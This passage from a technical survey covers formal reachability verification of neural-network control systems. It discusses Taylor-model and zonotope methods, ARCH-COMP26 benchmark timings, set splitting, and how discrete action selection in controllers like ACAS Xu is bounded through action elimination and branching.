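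**Taylor models through the network.** Sigmoid and tanh functions solve simple differential equations, so Verisig can treat the neurons as part of the plant and analyze them with a tool built for plants. This method excludes ReLUs. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Verisig verified a sigmoid controller in 27 seconds, compared with 1,467 for ReachNN, but ReachNN verified sigmoid controllers for two other plants on which Verisig failed. Verisig's successor, Verisig 2.0 (2021), propagates Taylor models through the layers directly. It counters wrapping by choosing coordinates that fit the current set and by absorbing the error interval into the polynomial so that later steps can track it.

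**Converting between representations.** Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, keep separate tools for the plant and the network but exchange more than boxes. Their plant tool uses Taylor models and their network tool uses zonotopes. To convert a Taylor model into a zonotope, they keep its linear part and enclose the rest in a box. For example, take

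$$0.6x_1^2 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 1.7, \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

The quadratic term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is $0.3 \pm 0.3$, so the zonotope's first coordinate is $2.0 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 \pm 0.3$. A zonotope of this form converts back to a Taylor model exactly, with ±0.3 as the error interval. The algorithm uses this conversion only for the commands and keeps the existing Taylor model for the states, which preserves the relations among the state variables from one control step to the next. The algorithm still loses some information at each exchange because it must enclose the network's output in a zonotope of the required form.

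Schilling and colleagues tested their method on a model of a unicycle with four state variables and a controller with 500 neurons. The unicycle reaches its goal region only at the end of 50 control steps, so the final bounds must be tight. NNV, a tool that discards most of the dependencies when it switches representations, ran out of memory. Sherlock proved the property in about 525 seconds, repeating the analysis for each of the controller's two outputs. Their method took 93 seconds, but it had to split the initial set into 24 boxes. Without splitting, its bound on one coordinate extended slightly beyond the goal region.

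### Kinks, smooth activations and the choice of polynomial

ReLU networks are hard to approximate with polynomials because the slope of $\max(0, x)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, while a polynomial's slope changes gradually. On $[-1, 1]$, the best polynomial of degree $n$ has an error of about $0.14/n$, so an error of 0.01 requires degree 14 and an error of 0.001 requires degree 140. Bernstein polynomials converge more slowly. Their error at $x = 0$ is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, so an error of 0.01 requires a degree of about 1,600. The function has no Taylor expansion around $x = 0$ because it has no derivative there.

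A kink in a ReLU controller causes no error if it lies outside the current set. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a polynomial of degree 1 in each of two inputs approximated a ReLU controller to within 0.001, which suggests that the network was nearly affine over these small sets. For ReLU controllers, keeping the sets small and using linear bounds is therefore often better than raising the polynomial's degree.

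For smooth activations, raising the degree can greatly reduce the error if the polynomial is the right kind. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares Taylor polynomials, which match a function's derivatives at one point, with Chebyshev interpolants, which match its values at points spread over the interval. The sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is smooth for all real $x$, but it becomes infinite at the complex numbers $\pm i\pi$, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only within a distance $\pi$ of 0. On any wider interval, a higher degree eventually makes the approximation worse. Chebyshev interpolants don't have this limit, and their error falls geometrically with the degree. The table gives the largest errors on $[-4, 4]$. Xie and Alanwar computed the sigmoid columns, and the last column scales the $0.14/n$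 estimate to this interval.

| Degree | Sigmoid, Taylor | Sigmoid, Bernstein | Sigmoid, Chebyshev | ReLU, best polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.018 |

Making a sigmoid steeper proportionally shrinks the radius of convergence of its Taylor series. For $1/(1 + e^{-x/\tau})$ centred on the switching point, this radius is $\pi\tau$, so the Taylor approximation is weakest where the controller changes its behaviour.

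Chebyshev polynomials have a much smaller advantage over Taylor polynomials in a control loop. Xie and Alanwar compared the two on TORA, a standard benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. They represented the sets as polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing products of noise symbols. For the published initial set, the two methods gave results that agreed to eight digits. They then enlarged the initial set until the analysis failed. With a sigmoid controller, Taylor polynomials of degree 4 could handle a set 76 times as wide as the published one, while Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree could handle one 102 times as wide. Doubling the Taylor degree did not allow a wider set.

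At 82 times the published width, just beyond the Taylor limit, the Taylor and Chebyshev sets stayed within 10% of each other for five control steps. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev set at step 7 and 3.6 times as wide at step 9. At step 10, it passed the threshold at which the researchers declare failure. This accelerating growth is consistent with each step adding an error that increases with the size of the set. The Chebyshev set stayed below the failure threshold for all ten steps but ended up eight times as wide as the true set.

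Wrapping explains part of the remaining looseness. In control loops where a sigmoid blends two levels of damping, the simulated states stayed within a width of 1 and eventually converged to a point. Even with polynomials of degree 8 and above, both computed sets exploded once they reached a width of about 1. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the box in which their method collects errors at every step, a problem that a better polynomial cannot fix.

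Their early experiments also overstated the benefit of the Chebyshev method. On several control loops it had handled initial sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor method could, but the ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after they tightened the Taylor error bounds. They found no benefit on a ReLU controller. Their proofs also apply only to a discrete-time approximation of the plant.

### Results from the 2026 competition

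ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) contains the latest results. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks use continuous commands. All tools ran on the same hardware, and developers chose their own tools' settings. CORA represents sets by polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach bounds the network by linear functions of the state and combines these with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses the conversion method of Schilling and colleagues. immrax analyses a different model, in which the network updates the command continuously.

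The table gives the time in seconds for each proof. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, tanh controller | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
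| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Cart-pole | 227 (smaller initial set) | undecided | – | – |

In some undecided cases, the tools could prove the property only for a smaller initial set. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking the initial ranges to a hundredth of their width, although simulations suggest that the controller is correct. CORA proved the cart-pole property only for an initial set 40% as wide in each dimension. The cart-pole controller runs every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high control frequency causes the difficulty, which is consistent with an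 error that enters at every step.

On the docking benchmark, CORA's computed set exploded over the 40 control steps, while the simulations appeared stable. This error growth alone would prevent a proof, even with a simpler safety condition. The benchmark's difficulty has been attributed to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, but that condition cannot be the whole explanation.

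Progress since 2025 has mostly been in speed. The tools settled essentially the same problems as the year before, but JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are small compared with those in single-call verification, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

### Splitting the initial set

Many of these proofs depend on splitting the initial set and analysing each piece separately. Smaller pieces tighten the bounds on both the plant and the network. For instance, halving a set's width quarters the error caused by leaving out a quadratic term in the plant's equations.

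The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving every range once produces 16 pieces for four state variables and 4,096 for twelve. Halving them all again produces 256 and about 17 million. Tools therefore split only the dimensions that matter most. For the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour even though it analysed them in parallel. JuliaReach used 240 boxes for the TORA system with a ReLU controller but did no splitting for the tanh and sigmoid controllers. The ReLU test also covers 20 seconds rather than 5, so the activation function may not be the only reason for the difference.

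In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett and colleagues (2021) chose linear bounds that are quick to compute and used some of the time saved for splitting. Besides uniform grids, they used simulated trajectories to decide which pieces to split further. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) developed a contraction-guided method that estimates how fast each computed box is growing and splits only those growing too fast. Several pieces can share one set of network bounds, so the method doesn't have to rerun the network analysis after every split.

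Much of the work on separate pieces can be redundant. In the unicycle example, Schilling and colleagues found that the sets computed from the 24 initial boxes soon overlapped, because the controller steered them all towards the same states. Splitting also does little to reduce errors that come from the method rather than from the width of the set. On the double pendulum, whose controller has two outputs, Sherlock diverged after one control step, and it still diverged after seven steps when every initial range was cut into 30,000 pieces.

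### Continuously updated control

immrax avoids the exchange between network and plant at each control step by assuming that the command always follows the current state, so that $\dot{x} = f(x, \kappa(x))$. It tracks bounds on the state as a single larger system of differential equations, and one simulation of that system yields the over-approximation. This is very fast, as the proofs in under 0.2 seconds for cruise control and TORA show.

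A proof for continuous control may not hold for a controller that samples the state and holds its command. For example, under continuous control, the state of the plant $\dot{x} = u$ with $u = -30x$ decays to zero. If the controller samples every 0.1 seconds, each control step gives $x(k+1) = x(k) - 3x(k) = -2x(k)$, so the state doubles in size and changes sign at every step.

A system can also meet its specification under sampled control and violate it under continuous control. Three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its specification with a controller that samples every 0.05 seconds. immrax analysed the pendulum under continuous control and reported a violation, which a simulation from a corner of the initial set confirms. The same three tools verified the attitude control benchmark, but the competition report gives conflicting results for immrax, with a violation in the table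 and a proof in the text.

An analyst can apply a continuous-time analysis to a sampled controller by bounding the effect of holding the command constant during each control step. If the state changes at a rate of at most $M$ and the network's slope is at most $\Lambda$, then during a step of length $T$ the held command differs from the continuously updated one by at most $\Lambda M T$. The analysis covers the sampled controller if it allows for a disturbance of this size, but the computed set is then larger, especially for steep networks and long control steps.

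### Training controllers that are easier to bound

Training can reduce approximation error. A network with gentler slopes changes its command less when the state changes, so it amplifies errors less. Methods that penalise wide output bounds during training also tend to leave fewer unstable neurons. The navigation benchmark tests this idea with two controllers of the same size, which must steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained with a method that models uncertainty about the state as a set and updates the weights using the whole set rather than individual points.

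The robustly trained controller was much easier to verify. CORA took 2.3 seconds instead of 412 and no longer needed recursive splitting. CROWN-Reach used 25 pieces instead of 640, and JuliaReach could verify only the robustly trained controller. The comparison covers a single task and one controller of each kind, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

Robustness also does not guarantee that a controller meets its specification. The double pendulum benchmark includes a controller labelled "more robust", with tighter safety limits than its "less robust" counterpart. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than six seconds to find a trajectory that violates those limits.

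## From bounds on scores to the set of possible actions

ACAS Xu selects the action with the lowest of five scores rather than issuing a continuous command. A small change in the state usually leaves the action unchanged, but at an action boundary, where two actions tie for the lowest score, it can switch the command from one turn rate to another. The analysis therefore has to determine every action the controller might choose in a given set of states.

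### Selection as a jump

If $y_i(s)$ is the score of action $i$ in state $s$, the controller selects

$$a(s) = \arg\min_i\, y_i(s).$$

In a ReLU network every score is a continuous function of the state, but the chosen action $a(s)$ is not. For example, if the state has one variable $h$ between 0 and 1, and two actions have scores $y_1 = 4h$ and $y_2 = 3h + 0.5$, the scores tie at $h = 0.5$. At $h = 0.499$ the scores are 1.996 and 1.997, so the controller picks action 1, which has the lower score. At $h = 0.501$ they are 2.004 and 2.003, so it picks action 2. If the actions are a strong left and a strong right turn, the turn rate changes by 6 degrees per second, however close together the two states are. Methods that need a finite slope bound, such as ReachNN, therefore do not apply across the boundary.

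Enclosing the command in an interval, here from −3 to 3 degrees per second, would include every turn rate in between, such as straight flight, even though the controller in the example never issues any of these intermediate rates. Clavière and colleagues instead list the possible commands and pair each with a box of states, which is feasible because the number of commands is finite.

### The elimination rule

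An action is possible on a set $X$ of states if $X$ contains a state in which no competitor scores lower. The analysis starts from the full list of actions and removes those it can prove impossible. It may remove an action only if it has proved that, at every state in $X$, some competitor scores lower. The simplest proof uses the same competitor $j$ throughout:

$$y_j(s) < y_i(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in X.$$

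Action $i$ then has a worse score than action $j$ at every state in $X$, so the controller cannot choose it. An action that stays on the list may still be impossible, but keeping it can at worst cause a false alarm. Weaker evidence, such as a higher score at the centre of $X$ or at many sampled states, does not justify removing an action.

Comparing an action with one other action at a time is sometimes not enough to rule it out. Suppose three actions have the scores $y_1 = 0.6$, $y_2 = h$ and $y_3 = 1 - h$. The lower of $y_2$ and $y_3$ never exceeds 0.5, so the controller never picks action 1. But $y_2$ is above 0.6 when $h$ is near 1, and $y_3$ is above 0.6 when $h$ is near 0, so neither stays below $y_1$ over the whole range of $h$. To rule out action 1, the analysis must either split the range of $h$ in the middle or compare action 1 with both other actions at once.

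### Separate score intervals

The easiest way to apply the rule is to bound each score separately, by $l_i \le y_i \le u_i$. Action $j$ certainly beats action $i$ if $u_j < l_i$. The analysis therefore finds the smallest upper bound and removes every action whose lower bound is above it. Here is an invented example with the five ACAS Xu actions:

| Action | Score interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
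| Strong left | [0.2, 0.5] | possible |
| Weak left | [0.4, 0.9] | possible |
| Clear of conflict | [0.7, 1.1] | removed |
| Weak right | [0.6, 0.8] | removed |
| Strong right | [0.1, 0.6] | possible |

The strong left turn has the smallest upper bound, 0.5. This rules out "clear of conflict" and the weak right turn, whose scores are always at least 0.6. The action with the smallest upper bound always remains, because its lower bound cannot exceed its upper bound. Clavière and colleagues use this kind of interval arithmetic to turn ReluVal's box of scores into a set of commands.

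Separate score intervals are imprecise because they ignore the dependency between the scores, which all come from the same state. For example, let $y_1 = 3h + 1$ and $y_2 = 3h + 0.5$, with $h$ between 0 and 1. The score intervals are $[1, 4]$ and $[0.5, 3.5]$, which overlap, so both actions seem possible. Action 1 would win if its score were 1 and the score of action 2 were 3.5, but the first value requires $h = 0$ and the second requires $h = 1$. In every state $y_1 - y_2 = 0.5$, so the controller always picks action 2, which has the lower score.

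Splitting the range of $h$ into small enough pieces removes action 1. On a piece of width $w$ that starts at $a$, the upper bound on $y_2$ is $3a + 3w + 0.5$ and the lower bound on $y_1$ is $3a + 1$, so the test succeeds if $w < 1/6$. Seven equal pieces are enough. If there are five inputs and the term $3h$ becomes $3(h_1 + \dots + h_5)$, the pieces must be narrower than $1/30$ in every dimension, and a uniform grid needs $31^5$ pieces, or about 29 million.

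In controllers derived from dynamic programming, the scores of different actions probably often rise and fall together. Each score estimates the total future cost or reward of taking one action now and the best available actions afterwards. A dangerous encounter raises the expected cost of every action, while the choice made in a single second often changes that cost only slightly. The scores can therefore vary widely over a set of states even if the differences between the actions' scores hardly change.

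### Bounding score differences

The analysis avoids this problem if it bounds the difference between two scores directly. The last layer of the network computes each score as $y_i = w_i \cdot z + b_i$, where $z$ contains the outputs of the last hidden layer. The difference is therefore also affine in $z$:

$$y_i - y_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot z + (b_i - b_j).$$

An analyst can add this expression to the network as an extra output and bound it like any other. Action $j$ always beats action $i$ if the lower bound is positive, and always loses to it if the upper bound is negative. With five actions, there are ten such differences to bound, one for each pair.

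Taking the difference first also cancels much of the error from the hidden layers. Let $z$ be the unstable neuron from the earlier example, with inputs between −1 and 3 and a triangle gap of 0.75, and suppose it has weights 3 and 2.9 in two scores. The gap makes the scores uncertain by 2.25 and 2.175, but their difference is uncertain by only $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$. The cancellation is only partial when the scores depend on different neurons, and the result depends on how well the method tracks relations between neurons in earlier layers.

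Differences also matter for controllers that choose at random, which Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse. These controllers use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, with higher scores making an action more likely. For two actions, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_1 - y_2)}},$$

which depends only on the difference. With the scores $3h + 1$ and $3h + 0.5$ it is always 0.62, but separate score intervals would bound it only between 0.08 and 0.97. The probabilities change smoothly with the state, so there is no jump at the point where the scores tie. In return, the analysis bounds the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. Bacci and Parker found that a naive choice of sets gave probability intervals too wide to be useful, and they split the sets repeatedly to narrow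 them.

### Splitting at action boundaries

If a set of states really does contain an action boundary, no bound on the scores can reduce the list to one action. The analysis can still determine which states lead to which action. Star sets suit this purpose because every score is an affine function of the same variables, $y_i = c_i + v_i \cdot \alpha$. Action $i$ has the lowest score, possibly tied with others, where

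$$(v_i - v_j) \cdot \alpha \le c_j - c_i \quad \text{for every competitor } j.$$

Each of these inequalities describes a half-space bounded by the states where two scores tie. Adding them to the star's inequalities gives another star, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* proves that a star is empty exactly when its inequalities have no solution. A linear program can therefore check whether action $i$ is possible on the star. Because the program includes the inequalities for all competitors at once, it also rules out action 1 in the earlier example with three scores, where that action would need both $h \ge 0.6$ and $h \le 0.4$.

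Any solutions to the inequalities form the part of the star on which the controller may pick action $i$. For the scores $4h$ and $3h + 0.5$, the split pairs action 1 with $[0, 0.5]$ and action 2 with $[0.5, 1]$. Without the split, the analysis would have to pair each action with the whole range, including impossible pairs such as action 1 at $h = 0.9$. The method of Clavière and colleagues has this weakness because it pairs every possible command with the whole box.

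The split is exact only if the stars represent the network exactly. With a relaxation, the parts can overlap. Suppose $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2 = 0.5$, with $x$ between −1 and 3. The true boundary is at $x = 0.5$. The triangle relaxation allows $y_1$ to be as high as $0.75(x + 1)$, which reaches 0.5 at $x = -1/3$. The analysis therefore pairs action 1 with $[-1, 0.5]$ and action 2 with $[-1/3, 3]$. Between $-1/3$ and $0.5$ it keeps both actions, although the controller always picks action 1 there. The analysis is still sound, and tighter bounds on the neuron would shrink the overlap.

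### Selection as a step-function layer

Another approach treats action selection as one more layer of the network. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, a master's thesis by Jiang (RWTH Aachen University, 2023), adds such a layer to star-set analysis. Its networks have a single output, which a step function rounds to the nearest value in an ordered list. In a thermostat example, the list contains 0 for "heater off" and 15 for "heater on", so the threshold is 7.5.

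For each star that reaches this layer, Jiang's algorithm computes the smallest and largest outputs and finds their classes. It then creates one star for each class from the lowest to the highest and sets the output to the value of that class. It does not add inequalities that restrict each new star to the states that produce its class. For example, if the output rises from 5 to 10 over a range of temperatures, the stars for "off" and "on" both keep the entire range. The exact method in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, which also covers step functions, splits the star at the step and treats each part separately.

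The thermostat results show how such looseness can matter. The thermostat must keep the temperature between 17 and 23 °C, and the network runs every 0.1 time units. The computed set fell below the lower limit between times 0.8 and 1.4, but sampled trajectories stayed within the limits, so the violation is probably a false alarm. Jiang attributes it to the binary decision, because the algorithm passes on the full initial set for each possible decision, which can make the computed sets too large.

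When a controller rounds a single continuous output to an ordered list of classes, the output cannot move from the first class to the third without passing through the second. Choosing the lowest of several scores imposes no such order, so a region where the controller picks a strong left turn can border one where it picks a strong right turn. With two actions, the selection is a step function of $y_1 - y_2$, with the step at zero. With more actions, the layer needs one step function for each pair of scores, and it selects action $i$ if $y_i$ is the lower score in every pair that includes it.

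### Testing each action in each cell

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the state space into small cells. For each cell and each action, a verifier searches for a state in the cell where that action has the best score. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the analysis removes the action from the cell's set of possible actions.

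Three ways of finding the actions were tested on the mountain car problem, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the controller can push left, push right or do nothing. The grid had 341,523 cells.

| Method | Cell–action pairs found | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 173 |
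| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 |

Sampling missed one action in one cell. An analysis that used this result could leave out states that the car can reach, and so produce a false proof. The same weakness affects maps of a controller's choices drawn from a finite set of points, such as the one Katz and colleagues show for ACAS Xu. Reluplex made the opposite error, which is harmless, by reporting three extra actions that occur just outside the cells. A stricter numerical tolerance removed them.

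Every cell has at least one possible action, so ReluVal's total means that at most 2,604 cells, or 0.8%, had more than one. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed every possible action in these cells and still proved that, without disturbances, the car reaches the goal from every starting state.

The number of queries can be large. For a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the same researchers used 3.65 million cells and nine advisories. This required 32.8 million queries, which took Reluplex 175 hours of processor time.

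### Why a finer grid leaves some cells undecided

Smaller cells cannot remove all ambiguity, because any cell that an action boundary passes through contains states with different actions. Consider a $d$-dimensional state space with sides of length 1, divided into cells of width $w$. It has $w^{-d}$ cells. A regular action boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer and a finite area, so it passes through roughly $w^{-(d-1)}$ cells, multiplied by a constant that depends on its area and orientation. The undecided share of all cells is therefore

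$$\frac{w^{-(d-1)}}{w^{-d}} = w,$$

up to the same constant. The share falls in proportion to the cell width, but the number of undecided cells grows whenever $d$ is at least 2.

The table shows the effect in five dimensions for a flat boundary at $x_1 = 0.51$:

| Cell width | All cells | Undecided cells | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 million | 160,000 | 5% |
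| 0.025 | 102.4 million | 2.56 million | 2.5% |

Refining only the undecided cells avoids most of the work on other cells but leaves this growth unchanged. Halving an undecided cell's width in every dimension produces 32 smaller cells, and in this example 16 of them still contain the boundary.

Better bounds reduce the number of undecided cells by a constant factor, but don't change how fast that number grows as the cells shrink. With the scores $4h$ and $3h + 0.5$, bounding each score separately leaves both actions possible in a band about seven cells wide around $h = 0.5$, whatever the cell width $w$. Bounding the difference between the scores leaves only the cell that contains the boundary. In $d$ dimensions, the number of undecided cells grows as $w^{-(d-1)}$ with either method.

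A safety proof can still succeed when a cell is undecided, because the system may be safe whichever action the controller picks. Refinement can help because the analysis then combines each action with a smaller range of states. The analyst can eliminate mixed cells by cutting them along the boundary itself, as star sets do, or by changing the controller. For example, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds the network's inputs to a grid before computing the scores, so all states in a grid cell get the same scores and hence the same action.

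### Ties

On an action boundary, two or more actions tie for the lowest score, even in exact arithmetic. Clavière and colleagues define the controller's choice as the argmin, which identifies a single action only when there is no tie. A complete model also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the tied action that comes first in a fixed list. Jiang's step function includes such a rule, because an output of exactly 7.5 counts as "heater on".

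If the analyst doesn't know the tie-breaking rule, it is sound to keep every tied action. The elimination rule does this because it removes an action only when a competitor's score is strictly lower. Splitting with the inequalities above has the same effect, since states on the boundary belong to both parts. The proof then holds however ties are broken.

Replacing "lower" with "lower or equal" can cause a false proof. If two actions tie for the lowest score throughout a set, the analysis would eliminate both, leaving no possible action and therefore no next states, so it would find no violation. A non-strict comparison is sound only if it follows the controller's tie-breaking rule. If the controller chooses the first tied action, the analysis may remove a later action whose score is never below that of an earlier one, but it may not remove an earlier action on the same grounds.

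Ties usually occupy a thin surface, but in a ReLU network they can fill a whole region. The scores $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 0.5)$ and $y_2 = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 0.5)$ are both zero for every $h$ up to 0.5, and action 1 has the lower score above that. The controller always picks action 1 if ties are broken in its favor, but otherwise picks action 2 in half of the states. An analysis that doesn't include the tie-breaking rule must keep both actions throughout that half, however fine its grid is. Exact ties over a region require the weights and constants to match exactly, which is unlikely after ordinary training, though rounding can create ties that don't exist in real arithmetic.

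Symmetry can also cause ties. Clavière and colleagues note that the collision-avoidance problem stays the same when left and right are swapped. A perfectly symmetric controller would therefore give a strong left turn and a strong right turn the same score in an exactly head-on encounter with no turn in progress. If these were the two best actions, the direction of the turn would depend only on the tie-breaking rule.

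## Branching when several actions remain possible

When the bounds on the scores leave several actions possible, the analysis must carry all of them into the next control step. It can enclose their commands in one interval and compute a single set of next states, or it can follow each command separately. The interval takes less computation but includes commands that the controller never issues. Following each command separately avoids this, but the number of branches can grow exponentially.

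### One interval or separate branches

Suppose an aircraft flies at 700 feet per second towards a stationary circular obstacle with a radius of 500 feet, whose centre is 7,000 feet ahead. The controller will command a turn of either −3 or +3 degrees per second. If the aircraft holds either turn, it stays more than 1,700 feet from the obstacle's centre. The interval [−3, 3] also contains straight flight, which hits the obstacle after 9.3 seconds, and constant turns slower than about 0.8 degrees per second, which hit it too. An analysis that uses the interval therefore reports a collision, although neither of the controller's two possible turns can cause one.

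An interval spanning the possible commands does less harm when the plant is linear and the safe region is convex, like a range of temperatures. From a given starting state, an intermediate command then leads to a state on the line between those produced by the two extreme commands. If both of those states are safe, every state between them is safe too. This holds for only one control step, because in the next step the network may output actions for the intermediate states that it would never output on a real trajectory. In collision avoidance, the airspace around an obstacle is not convex, so an intermediate command can lead to an unsafe state in the first step even if both extreme commands lead to safe ones.

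An analysis can also combine branching with intervals. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) assumes that a pilot follows each advisory with an acceleration within fixed limits. It branches over the advisories and uses an interval for the acceleration under each one. Here the intermediate values belong in the computed set because a pilot can produce them.

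### How branches multiply

With $P$ actions, one set of states can have up to $P$ successors after one control step and $P^k$ after $k$ steps. Five actions over 20 steps allow $5^{20}$ sequences, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. Even if only two actions remain possible at each step, there are about a million sequences.

Some of these branches may start from a spurious action, one that the analysis failed to rule out although the controller never chooses it. All the states that follow from it are unreachable. A spurious action at step $j$ can produce up to $P^{k-j}$ spurious branches by step $k$. More accurate analysis in later steps doesn't remove them, because it still starts from unreachable states. In ACAS Xu, the spurious action also becomes the previous advisory, so the next step analyses a different network from the one the aircraft would run.

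A spurious branch can also end up far from the real trajectory, however small the error in the scores. For example, suppose two aircraft start together at 700 feet per second, and one makes a strong left turn for one second while the other makes a strong right turn. After ten more seconds of straight flight, they are about 770 feet apart, which is more than the 500-foot collision radius.

Separate branches help only if the ambiguity ends. In the obstacle example, if both turns remain possible every second, one branch alternates between left and right. It drifts only about 180 feet sideways in ten seconds and hits the obstacle, much as straight flight does. Whether the real controller could alternate this way depends largely on how it responds to its own previous advisory.

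### The algorithm of Clavière and colleagues

Clavière and colleagues follow each command separately but limit the number of branches. They store the reachable states as a list of pairs, each consisting of a box of plant states and the command in force. For every pair, one control step proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm runs a validated simulation of the plant under the pair's command, dividing the control step into substeps. A fixed-point theorem gives the box for each whole substep, and numerical integration with a bound on the truncation error gives the tighter box at its end.
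2. It selects the network that belongs to the command in force. Interval arithmetic converts the box at the start of the control step into ranges for the network's inputs, such as the distance and angle to the intruder.
3. ReluVal bounds the network's scores over those ranges, and the elimination rule then gives the set of possible actions.
4. The algorithm pairs the box at the end of the control step with each possible action. These pairs are the starting point for the next step.

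The proof succeeds if no box computed in step 1 overlaps the unsafe set and every branch terminates within the time limit. For ACAS Xu, a branch terminates when its whole box lies outside the range of the ownship's sensors.

Step 4 pairs each action with the whole box, including states that evolved from samples for which the network chose something else.

To prevent exponential growth, the algorithm limits the number of pairs to $\Gamma$. If there are more, it finds the two pairs with the same command whose box centres are closest, replaces their boxes with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats this until at most $\Gamma$ pairs remain. It never joins boxes with different commands, so $\Gamma$ must be at least $P$. With $\Gamma = 5$ and 20 control steps, one initial box requires at most 96 plant simulations and as many network analyses. The time grows linearly with the number of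 steps.

Joining is sound because it only enlarges the computed set, but it can reintroduce the error of the interval method. Suppose the aircraft has turned left for several seconds in one branch and right in another, and now flies straight in both. The branches have the same command, so the algorithm may join them, and the joined box also contains the states in the middle, where the aircraft never turned. A higher limit keeps more branches separate but makes the analysis take longer.

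### The ACAS Xu experiment

In the ACAS Xu result mentioned earlier, this algorithm proved 90.3% of the initial states safe after about 12 days on 24 cores. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder holds its course, and the ownship starts with the advisory "clear of conflict". The analysis covers 20 seconds from the moment the intruder comes within sensor range.

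The 198,764 initial cells combine 629 arcs of the starting circle, each 80 feet long, with 316 heading ranges of 0.01 radians. The limit $\Gamma$ was 5, the lowest possible value, and each control step had ten substeps. Each subdivision halved an unproved cell's ranges for both position coordinates and the heading, producing eight smaller cells. The 90.3% is the share of cells proved, counting partly proved cells as fractions, and not the probability that an encounter ends safely.

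For the undecided 9.7%, either a computed box touched the collision circle or the analysis could not show that every branch leaves sensor range in time. Contact does not prove a collision, because it may result from loose score bounds, from pairing states with commands they would not produce, or from joining boxes. With $\Gamma$ at its minimum, joining was probably frequent wherever several actions remained possible. Finer cells or a higher limit might settle more cases, and Clavière and colleagues suggest adding a search for unsafe trajectories. Some undecided states may be unsafe, since Bak and Tran later found real collisions by working backwards from unsafe states.

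Undecided states are most common when the intruder approaches from ahead on the left or right. For these encounters, the proof covered about 75% of the initial states, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere, and took at least 50 times as long. Clavière and colleagues suggest that these encounters are the most critical. Another possible explanation is that the controller changes its advice more often in them, which creates more branches and more joining. In either case, a monitor could use the map to switch to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in an unproved cell.

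### Fixed cells for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer limit branching by dividing the states into fixed cells in advance. The search described earlier finds the possible actions in each cell. For each action, they bound the states the aircraft can reach one second later and mark every cell that this region overlaps. If two branches reach the same cell with the same previous advisory, the analysis continues with only one, so the number of cells limits the number of branches. Branches that pass the intruder on opposite sides stay in separate cells, and the cells between them remain unmarked.

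This method loses precision because it enlarges every region to whole cells at every step. Once reached, a cell that overlaps its own successor region stays in the reachable set forever. In the mountain car study, this made the car appear stuck on the hillside in the analysis until Julian and Kochenderfer divided the cells there more finely. They also added disturbances to the control input, which is −1, 0 or 1. They proved that the car reaches the goal for disturbances of up to 0.25. In worst-case simulations, the car succeeded for any disturbance below 0.5, so much of the gap may be over-approximation error.

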